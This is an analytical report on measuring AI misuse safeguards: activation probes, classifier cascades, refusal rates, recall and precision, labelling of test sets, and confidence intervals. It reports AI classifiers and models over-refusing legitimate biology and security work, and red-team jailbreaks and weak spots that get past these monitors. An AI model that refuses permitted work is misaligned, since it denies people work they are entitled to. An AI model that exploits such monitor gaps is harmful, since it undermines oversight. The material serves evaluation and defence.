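
A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of activations. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

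*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*)

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns the total in brackets, called the logit, into a number between 0 and 1. This number, *p*ₜ, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given the text so far. Training sets only *W* and *b* and leaves the protected model unchanged.

Cunningham and colleagues improved this basic probe by averaging its logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training, because a single odd token can give a harmless text a high score. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, which is simpler to compute.

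The other change deals with a mismatch between the labels and the task. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore gave each token's error a weight that rises steeply with the probe's suspicion:

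*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*/*τ*)

In this formula, *z*ₜ is the averaged logit at token *t*, the sum runs over the tokens that count, and *τ* controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the tokens with the highest logits. With this weighting, a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful conversation adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation adds a lot. This is appropriate because one alarm is enough to cut off the rest of an answer.

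A probe needs very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model as the classifier would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

They tested the probe on roughly 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts they had never used for training. With thresholds again set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Two classifiers with the same refusal rate on general conversations can therefore differ in how often they flag harmless scientific requests.

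Developers have to train a new probe for each model, as OpenAI does with its activation classifiers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe with a fixed cybersecurity policy for one model, and does not establish whether the method would work on other deployed systems. Extending the method to biological weapons would require separate training data, policies and tests. The researchers used a language model to label the data and excluded unlabelled passages from both training and testing. If those passages were the most ambiguous, the test was easier than real use. The researchers hope to build probes that follow a policy supplied at the time of use, as OpenAI's reasoning monitor does, but this remains an open problem.

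### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This makes combining the probe with a classifier useful, for the same reason that Yang's text-matching rules helped a language-model judge more than a second judge did. Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger classifier gave a lower attack success rate than either did alone.

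The final system uses the probe twice. It first screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The system then combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

A probe score that strongly suggests misuse can therefore still lead to a refusal when the separate classifier's score only weakly suggests otherwise.

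Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a system normally judges live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges.

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the earlier versions, including their own rebuilt version of the first generation:

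| Version | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.0051 |

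The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The same summary reports an 87% drop in refusals for the new system. This compares the system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-percentage-point increase that Anthropic measured in 2025 on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt first generation, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. These rates come from different periods and different protected models, so small differences may not mean much.

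The counts are too small for the falling rates to be strong evidence of improved robustness. One more or one fewer discovery would have changed the final system's rate a lot. If that system had been as easy to break as the first generation, red-teamers would have been expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and a Poisson calculation gives about a 12% chance that they would have found one or none. The final system may well be harder to break, especially since Anthropic had by then started giving red-teamers sample questions and marking guides, which probably helped them.

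### How refusal rates and attack success relate to recall and precision

Anthropic's two main measures are easy to mistake for the ones that OpenAI publishes. Attack success is related to recall, but it describes the whole system. In the 2025 automated test, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were added. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked:

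1 − 4.4 / 86 = 0.949

This is roughly the classifiers' recall on successful jailbreaks. However, Anthropic counts an attack as successful only if the answer is detailed enough, so a forbidden but vague answer that gets through would count as a failed attack. An ordinary recall test would count it as a miss.

The refusal rate is the share of all traffic that the system flags, or (TP + FP) / all cases. When nearly all users are honest, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate, so here it would be at most about 0.05%, and lower if many of the refusals were correct. Anthropic's summary describes the figure as a rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused.

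The refusal rate gives very little information about precision. Suppose the system refuses 50 of 100,000 conversations. Precision is 80% if 40 of the 50 came from attackers and 4% if only 2 did, but the refusal rate is 0.05% in both cases.

Publishing these measures still makes practical sense. Anyone who runs the system can count refusals, while calculating precision requires experts to read the flagged conversations and decide which were harmful. Measuring attack success also suits Anthropic's main worry, a universal jailbreak. A classifier could have high average recall on a large set of attacks and still fail almost every time against one method, which a serious attacker would then use.

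A refusal rate for all traffic includes people who never ask about anything sensitive, so it can understate how often the system refuses users such as biologists. If 1% of conversations concerned biology and all the refusals fell on them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of biology conversations.

### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Google DeepMind's results are closer to the usual measures. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured false positives and missed attacks on separate test sets, and recall is one minus their miss rate. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

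The table compares three classifiers: the probe selected for further experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt, and a basic linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Basic linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts, short | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary coding prompts, very long | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
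| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| **Recall** | | | |
| Short attack requests | 91.4% | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | 97.0% | 93.9% | 0.9% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 73.8% | 86.5% | 36.7% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 97.6% | 91.3% | 29.5% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks | 57.5% | 79.4% | 52.4% |

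The basic probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averages over all the tokens. Such prompts can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, so a few suspicious tokens barely change the average. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest result. This can lead it to flag harmless prompts, because a very long prompt has many windows and only one needs to score high. Another probe that relied on its highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

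Kramár and colleagues could also have trained on long prompts directly. That worked about as well, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

To choose each probe's threshold, the researchers gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless security question. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare and that occasionally flagging a security question is acceptable. On a combined error score with similar priorities, the selected probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%. The probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. But it missed 42% of newly generated jailbreaks, so its low combined score would be a poor guide to how it handles attackers.

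The researchers also tried a cascade, in which the probe classified exchanges as harmless or harmful when it was confident and passed the rest, about 8% of cases, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can clear an exchange alone but needs a second classifier before a refusal. Google's cascade had a lower measured error than either classifier alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything, although the margins of error were wide.

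These false positive rates aren't directly comparable to Anthropic's much lower 0.05%, because the two companies measured them on different kinds of prompts. Google's 6.7% comes from security questions that experts chose because they resemble attacks. Even Google's ordinary test prompts were about coding, while Anthropic's figure covers all kinds of traffic to Claude. Every classifier in the table wrongly flagged many harmless security questions and still missed attacks, which supports the idea that cyber misuse is hard to separate from legitimate work.

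### Anthropic's biology and cyber classifiers in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was also using probes against cyber misuse. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes these probes as similar to Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's later top models come in two forms that share an underlying model. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict biology and cyber safeguards, while Claude Mythos is for vetted users and has looser ones. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model may answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

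For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately began with a biology classifier that blocked almost everything in the field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this let the company release the model for other uses while working on a more precise classifier. The first version had a wide safety margin, meaning it blocked a lot of content that was very likely harmless but close to something dangerous.

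The safeguards also affected uses far removed from weapons research. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, in independent testing affected by the safeguards, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Students, doctors and people with everyday health questions should get most of the benefit. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

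The 85% figure is a change in how often the classifier fires, so it doesn't give the false positive rate of either the old or the new classifier, or show whether recall fell. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no number for this.

In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new cyber classifier for Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. The technique had prompted the US government to impose export controls on the models. The figure measures recall on one known attack, and a classifier that Anthropic built with that attack in mind should do well on it.

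Claude Opus 5, released the same month, had much less intrusive cyber safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's claim that its classifiers would trigger 85% less often, and notes that the trigger rate on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Measures of resistance to attack changed little. Anthropic's classifiers were still more cautious on FrontierBench than OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never triggered.

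Anthropic widened the margin again as its models became better at hacking. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, acknowledges that the classifiers will block some harmless and borderline work. It reports that they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but are more likely to trigger than with Opus 5. Anthropic loosened the policy on one task by letting all Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, while making the classifier more cautious near the remaining boundaries.

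Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a similar compromise. The model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as Opus 5's, but with a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while Anthropic works on the false positive rate, so the two models can block different amounts of harmless work under the same written rules. Anthropic considered the Opus 5.5 cyber safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's and had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

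In November, Anthropic again released its model in two forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They differ only in their safeguards, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" made it possible to offer that model to all users.

This arrangement helps measure how much false positives reduce performance. If both forms attempt the same harmless tasks, the safeguards should account for any consistent gap between their scores. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the 5.1 models, paddo (2026) makes this comparison using Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos, which paddo attributes to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

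## How test sets are built and labelled

Recall and precision describe a classifier and a test set together. Google's selected probe caught 97.6% of publicly known jailbreaks but only 57.5% of newly generated ones, so its recall on a mixture depends on the proportions:

recall = (share of known jailbreaks × 97.6%) + (share of new jailbreaks × 57.5%)

The same probe at the same threshold would have 93.6% recall on a test set with nine known jailbreaks for every new one, and 61.5% recall if those proportions were reversed. Labels also affect the results, because changing the definition of harmful can turn a correct flag into a false alarm.

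### Where the cases come from

Testers draw on five main sources and often mix them:

| Source | Usual effect on recall | Usual effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| Representative traffic | Very uncertain, because it contains few harmful cases | Low, because harmful cases are rare |
| Borderline cases | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Earlier misses | Zero for the old classifier, and often high for a new one tuned on them | None to measure without harmless cases |
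| Red-team conversations | Lowers it if the attacks are new to the classifier | None to measure without harmless cases |
| Synthetic cases | Raises it if they resemble the training data | Raises it if the harmless cases are obvious |

A random sample of traffic shows how a classifier treats ordinary users. But if 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 contains only about 10 harmful ones. Testers therefore tend to get harmful cases elsewhere and use traffic mainly for harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues combined user traffic, stripped of personal details, with prompts from capability tests and synthetic prompts to get the ordinary harmless prompts for their tests.

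Harmless cases that look dangerous are harder to find. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer networks in a US college competition. The setting guarantees that the requests were legitimate, so labellers don't have to infer this from the wording. The set can measure false positives but not recall, and the models tested date from 2024.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the choice of difficult cases can affect a result. Its 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. One is a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are written without such words, and the danger is hidden in attached data. One is a request for help producing a protein, and only the sequence file reveals that the protein is a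 toxin.

Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks, and nearly all refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. If a refusal counts as a flag, the false positive rate for those combinations is higher than their recall, which is worse than flagging at random. Wintermute and colleagues attribute this to filters that react to surface wording. The same filters would score much better on a test set in which the dangerous requests also sounded dangerous.

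A test set built from a classifier's earlier misses is useful for checking that an old weakness has not returned. It is a poor basis for comparing two companies' classifiers, because it contains only one company's known failures.

Synthetic cases are cheap to produce and can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, but each generating model has its own style, which may affect the measured recall. In a commissioned study, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial filter for fraud, bullying and similar harms on 2,332 synthetic messages. Recall was 93.6% on messages from Claude and 89.5% on messages from Gemini, which together wrote nearly all of the set. On a small control group from Qwen, a third model family, recall was 67.9% (19 of 28 harmful messages).

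The same problem could easily affect misuse classifiers, although this filter has nothing to do with biology or hacking and 28 messages is a small sample. Anthropic trains its classifiers on texts that Claude helped generate, so a test set written by Claude might resemble the training data more than an attacker's messages would.

Generated cases can also have the wrong label. Tuzhykov asked the models for harmless near-copies of harmful messages. A separate model classified 38 of Gemini's first 71 outputs as still containing the harmful part, compared with 4 of Claude's 90. If these had stayed in the set as "harmless", correctly flagging them would have counted as a false alarm. Tuzhykov tightened the instructions and generated those cases again.

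Testers need to keep test cases from any source separate from the cases used to build the classifier. Kramár and colleagues used each prompt in only one of the training, threshold-setting and final test sets. They also used different kinds of data for the final test than for setting the threshold, because a threshold chosen on very similar data would make the classifier look better than it is.

### Who decides what is harmful

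For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI used synthetic labels to test the topical classifier and expert labels to test the reasoning monitor. This division makes sense because recognising a subject is much easier than judging how much an answer would help an attacker.

Language models can label far more cases than experts can, and their labels often match the experts'. In *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, a committee of three models chose the same severity level as experts 91.4% of the time. All the disagreements were between neighbouring levels on a five-level scale. A one-level error may not matter much if both levels are allowed or both are forbidden, but it reverses the label if the line between allowed and forbidden falls between them.

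*BioDisclose* (2026) measures errors at such a line. Its automated evaluator checks whether a biomedical answer gives detailed or procedurally complete information. Compared with human labels, the evaluator had a recall of 0.911 and a precision of 0.854. The most serious errors were near the line, where some long, technical answers gave little practical help and some short ones gave away a few important details. A tester who used this evaluator to label cases couldn't rely much on a difference of a few percentage points between two classifiers.

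Automated labelling can also leave out difficult cases. The language model that labelled the data for *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* labelled a passage only if every path it followed through a set of policy questions led to the same verdict. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages that received a label, at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set. The same process labelled the probe's training data, so the probe may have learned the labeller's mistakes as well as the policy, and the test would count those mistakes as correct.

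*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) used five language models as judges and calculated their agreement on the 2,488 of 3,133 prompts where all five returned a usable label. If the other 645 prompts were harder to judge, the agreement figure is too high.

Experts also disagree, especially about dual-use work. For *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built 430 tasks around software vulnerabilities and made three requests about each. The first asks the model to find and explain the flaw. The second asks for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that triggers the flaw. The third asks for an exploit that uses the flaw to do something such as steal data. They always count the first request as safe and the third as risky.

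Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a working attack. Pairs of experts gave the same rating in only 52.5% of comparisons. Saebo and colleagues treat ratings of 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky. With just these two categories, pairs of experts still disagreed 17.6% of the time.

Human annotators agreed much more closely in *BioDisclose* than the cybersecurity experts did, with a kappa of 0.932 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Part of the difference may be that the *BioDisclose* annotators judged finished answers, in which they could see the help given, while the cybersecurity experts had to judge what a minimal correct answer to a request would provide.

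Saebo and colleagues also tested their ratings by asking two AI models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. With a proof of concept rated 4, successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 for a DeepSeek model and from 21 to 26 for MiMo, another open-weight model. With one rated 3, they rose from 14 to 17 out of 24 for the DeepSeek model and from 11 to 18 for MiMo. Proofs of concept helped mainly when they were rated 3 or higher, which supports setting the cutoff at 3.

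Labellers also need a rule for what users say about their purpose. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, told experts to ignore the stated purpose and judge only the technical content, because attackers can lie. In their example, two requests were for the same actions, including collecting stored passwords and deleting the logs, but three leading models refused one and carried out the other because the opening words differed. One of these decisions must be wrong under content-only labels, though both could be right under a policy that considers the stated purpose.

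Testers' wording can affect the score. Saebo and colleagues took 50 of their tasks and added openings such as a claim to be testing a client's network. The openings barely changed the results for three of the five models, but GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests without an opening and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one.

### What disagreement does to both scores

Labelling errors can make even a perfect classifier score poorly. If an expert labels a harmless conversation as harmful, a classifier that correctly lets it through is counted as having missed it, and measured recall falls. If an expert labels a harmful conversation as harmless, a correct flag is counted as a false alarm, and measured precision falls.

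When harmful cases are rare, mislabelling even a small share of the harmless ones can greatly lower a classifier's measured recall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful and a classifier flags exactly those 100. If the experts wrongly mark 1% of the 9,900 harmless conversations as harmful, the test set appears to contain 199 harmful conversations, and the classifier's measured recall is 100 / 199, about 50%.

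The cybersecurity ratings give an idea of the effect on a balanced test set. Suppose there is a correct answer for each request and each expert is wrong independently with probability *e*. Two experts disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.176, so *e* ≈ 0.098

If an expert who mislabels 10% of both harmful and harmless requests labelled a test set that was half harmful, a perfect classifier would score about 90% on both recall and precision. A majority vote among three such experts would reduce the labelling error to about 3%. In practice, voting probably helps less, because experts tend to mislabel the same confusing requests. Some dual-use requests also have no correct label until the company decides how much risk it will accept.

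Testers can avoid some disagreement over labels by leaving out disputed cases. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) included a prompt only if the expert reviewers reached a consensus to approve it. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the cases that are hardest for a classifier.

The choice of policy can change precision even when every label follows it perfectly. In *CyberDualEval*, GPT-6 Astra refused 865 requests, including all 430 proofs of concept, all 430 exploits and 5 requests for analysis. The paper's counts give these scores:

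| Requests that count as harmful | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits only | 100% | 50% |
| Exploits and proofs of concept rated 3 or 4 | 100% | 81% |
| Exploits and all proofs of concept | 100% | 99% |

All three rows describe the same 865 refusals.

### Misses that never enter the test set

A company usually learns about harmful conversations because something flagged them. If its reviewers build the test set by reading only conversations the classifier flagged, every harmful case in the set is one the classifier caught, so the classifier's measured recall would be 100% no matter how many attacks it had missed.

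The obvious remedy is to read conversations that the classifier didn't flag, but this takes an enormous amount of work. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier's recall is 95%. The share of conversations that are harmful and missed is:

0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1/200,000

Reviewers would have to read about 200,000 conversations to find one miss. At one minute each, this would take more than 3,300 hours. One miss is far too few to estimate recall reliably, and finding ten would require reading about two million.

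A smaller review that finds no harmful conversations gives little reassurance. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find none harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3 in 10,000. The classifier catches only 0.95 harmful conversations per 10,000, so the result is consistent with recall as low as 0.95 / (0.95 + 3), or 24%.

Stratified sampling makes the search more efficient. Reviewers divide the unflagged conversations into groups, read a larger share of the more suspicious groups, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose ten million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones. The classifier misses 50 of these, and 40 of the 50 are among the 100,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations from that group, they should find about 4 misses. Because they read a tenth of the group, they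 would estimate that it contains about 40. Reading 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random would probably turn up none.

The other 10 misses are scattered among about 9.9 million conversations with low scores. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these would almost certainly find none. If they did find one, it would count as 990 misses, and their recall estimate would fall to about 48%. Stratified sampling therefore works well for near misses but poorly for a jailbreak that makes a dangerous conversation look ordinary to the classifier.

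Choosing the suspicious group with a different kind of detector helps catch cases the monitor misses, since Yang found that text-matching rules and language-model judges missed few of the same cases. Cases from OpenAI's investigators can help for the same reason, if the investigators found them through leads other than the monitor's flags. But neither method gives a random sample of the misses, so neither can establish the monitor's recall on real traffic.

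### Sampling error in the o3 and o4-mini test

Even a well-chosen test set leaves some uncertainty because it contains a limited number of cases. In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with an early version of its reasoning monitor for biological and chemical risks. Red-teamers had spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological help and had marked 309 conversations as unsafe. In a simulation, the monitor missed 4 of these conversations, which gives a recall of 305 / 309, or 98.7% (OpenAI, 2025).

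A different set of 309 conversations from similar red-teaming might have produced 2 misses or 8. A confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. The Wilson interval suits high recall figures like this one. For a measured recall *p* on *n* cases, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 305/309 and *n* = 309, the interval runs from about 96.7% to 99.5%. The monitor's true miss rate on such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.3%.

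Tuzhykov uses Wilson intervals because the more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable on samples of a few hundred. For example, if the monitor had caught all 309 conversations, the familiar formula would have given an interval from 100% to 100%, with no allowance for uncertainty. The lower limit of the Wilson interval would have been 98.8%.

The real uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests. The formula treats the 309 conversations as independent, but a red-teamer who finds a method that works is likely to reuse it. If many conversations used the same few methods, the test provided less information than 309 separate attacks would. OpenAI also gave no precision for this test, which contained only unsafe conversations.

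OpenAI ran the monitor on conversations the red-teamers had already finished, so nobody could react to a block. OpenAI warned that the simulation did not cover attackers who try a new strategy after being blocked, and said it relied on additional human monitoring for them.

Three months later, ChatGPT Agent's reasoning monitor had a lower recall, 83.8%, on a test that deliberately included attacks an earlier version had missed. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the monitor had become worse.

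### Tests designed by outsiders

A company that writes its own policy, picks its own test cases and reports its own score has many chances to make the test easier, even unintentionally. Outside benchmarks reduce this problem, but most test the protected model and its classifiers together.

SecureBio's BioTIER contains 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorates: 398 that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. If the AI company's filter doesn't block a request, three language models vote on whether the answer contains what the user asked for.

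OpenAI reports that the refusal rate rose from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and this rise is unlikely to be chance. If SecureBio used all 542 prompts, the 95% Wilson intervals are 61% to 71% for Sol and 79% to 86% for Astra. The evidence that Astra is more cautious with benign prompts is weaker. Sol answered 99% of them and Astra 95.3%, but the intervals overlap, and the difference is only about five prompts.

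BioTIER scores the model and its classifiers together, and the share of refusals that comes from each can change quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again on July 2. Its refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and the filter's share of those refusals went from 0% to almost 100%. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same period. An outside score can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

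Overall averages also hide weak spots. One of BioTIER's most dangerous themes, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models in the study answered every prompt on that theme, so a high average would not protect against an attacker interested in it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest rate in the study, but answered only 76.3% of the benign ones. Ten of the 24 benign themes are deliberately close to dangerous subjects, and the wrong refusals clustered there, so this result doesn't imply that the model would refuse a quarter of ordinary biology questions.

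Wintermute and colleagues count filter blocks and model refusals separately. On their Routine tasks, the filter around GPT-5.5 blocked 40%, and the model refused another 4%. Separate counts still don't fully isolate the classifier, because a block hides whether the model would have refused, and a refusal leaves nothing harmful for an output classifier to catch. A cleaner test would put the classifiers around a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to answer even dangerous requests.

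*CyberDualEval* comes closer to testing the classifiers alone, because company filters produced 99.5% of the refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded for closed models. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Of these five, GPT-6 Astra refused the fewest safe requests and Claude Opus 5.5 the most, which gives them precisions of about 81% and 66%. More than half of the test requests were risky, so both precisions would be much lower on real traffic.

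The filters around these five models achieved perfect recall by blocking every proof of concept, including the 157 that experts had rated 1 or 2, so the test doesn't show that they could tell a low-risk demonstration from a high-risk one. The test also scores each request separately, whereas *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) provides about 6,200 multi-message records for testing monitors on whole conversations.

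## Precision on real traffic and the choice of threshold

On *CyberDualEval*, GPT-6 Astra and its filters refused every risky request and their precision was about 81%, but more than half of the test requests were risky. If only 1% of real cybersecurity requests were risky, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 3.5%.

A tester can make this correction for any classifier from its recall *r*, its false positive rate *f* and the base rate *p*. Among *N* conversations, *pN* are harmful, and the classifier flags *rpN* of these. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and it wrongly flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of them. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so *N* cancels out:

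precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier with 95% recall catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, it raises about 5,000 false alarms, and its precision is 16%. If it wrongly flags 0.38%, it raises about 38,000 false alarms, and its precision is about 2.4%. At five minutes per flagged conversation, reviewers would need about 500 hours in the first case and 3,200 in the second. The 0.05% and 0.38% rates come from Anthropic's refusal figures for its newer and older classifiers. Those figures are close to false positive rates if nearly all users are honest.

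The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed base rate | Precision if *f* = 0.05% | Precision if *f* = 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.25% |

A forecast for harassment gives a rough sense of how rare policy violations are. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last answer in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy, or close to 1 in 10,000. Serious attempts to make a biological weapon are presumably much rarer. The estimate also relies on automatic labels, which OpenAI warns may be imprecise for rare behaviour. A company that measures its base rate with a classifier faces the same precision problem it is trying to solve, because false alarms can outnumber real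 cases.

When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than raising recall does. In the 16% example, perfect recall would raise precision only to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 28%. To get precision above 50%, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations.

### Why precision on a test set doesn't reveal the false positive rate

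Readers can't work backwards from a published precision unless they know how much of the test set was harmful. Rearranging the formula, with *P* for precision, gives:

*f* = *r* × (1 − *P*)/*P* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

OpenAI reported a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 for ChatGPT Agent's reasoning monitor, but not the share of harmful cases in the test. The monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless cases if 30% of all cases were harmful, and about 46% if half were. Neither rate would apply to ordinary conversations, because the test used difficult cases and the topical classifier keeps most harmless traffic away from the monitor.

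The topical classifier's precision is more informative, because OpenAI tested it on cases resembling real traffic. Its recall was 0.960 and its precision was 0.737, so it flags about 1.3 items for every item that is actually about biology. If 5% of traffic concerned biology, the reasoning monitor would run on about 6.5% of all traffic.

Some tests find no false alarms but still leave precision very uncertain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens genetic-engineering plans made by AI agents. It refused none of 288 legitimate plans, and the 95% upper limit on its refusal rate was 1.03%, so the result is consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from zero to 1.03%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 95% recall, precision would be 100% at the low end of that range and below 1% at the high end.

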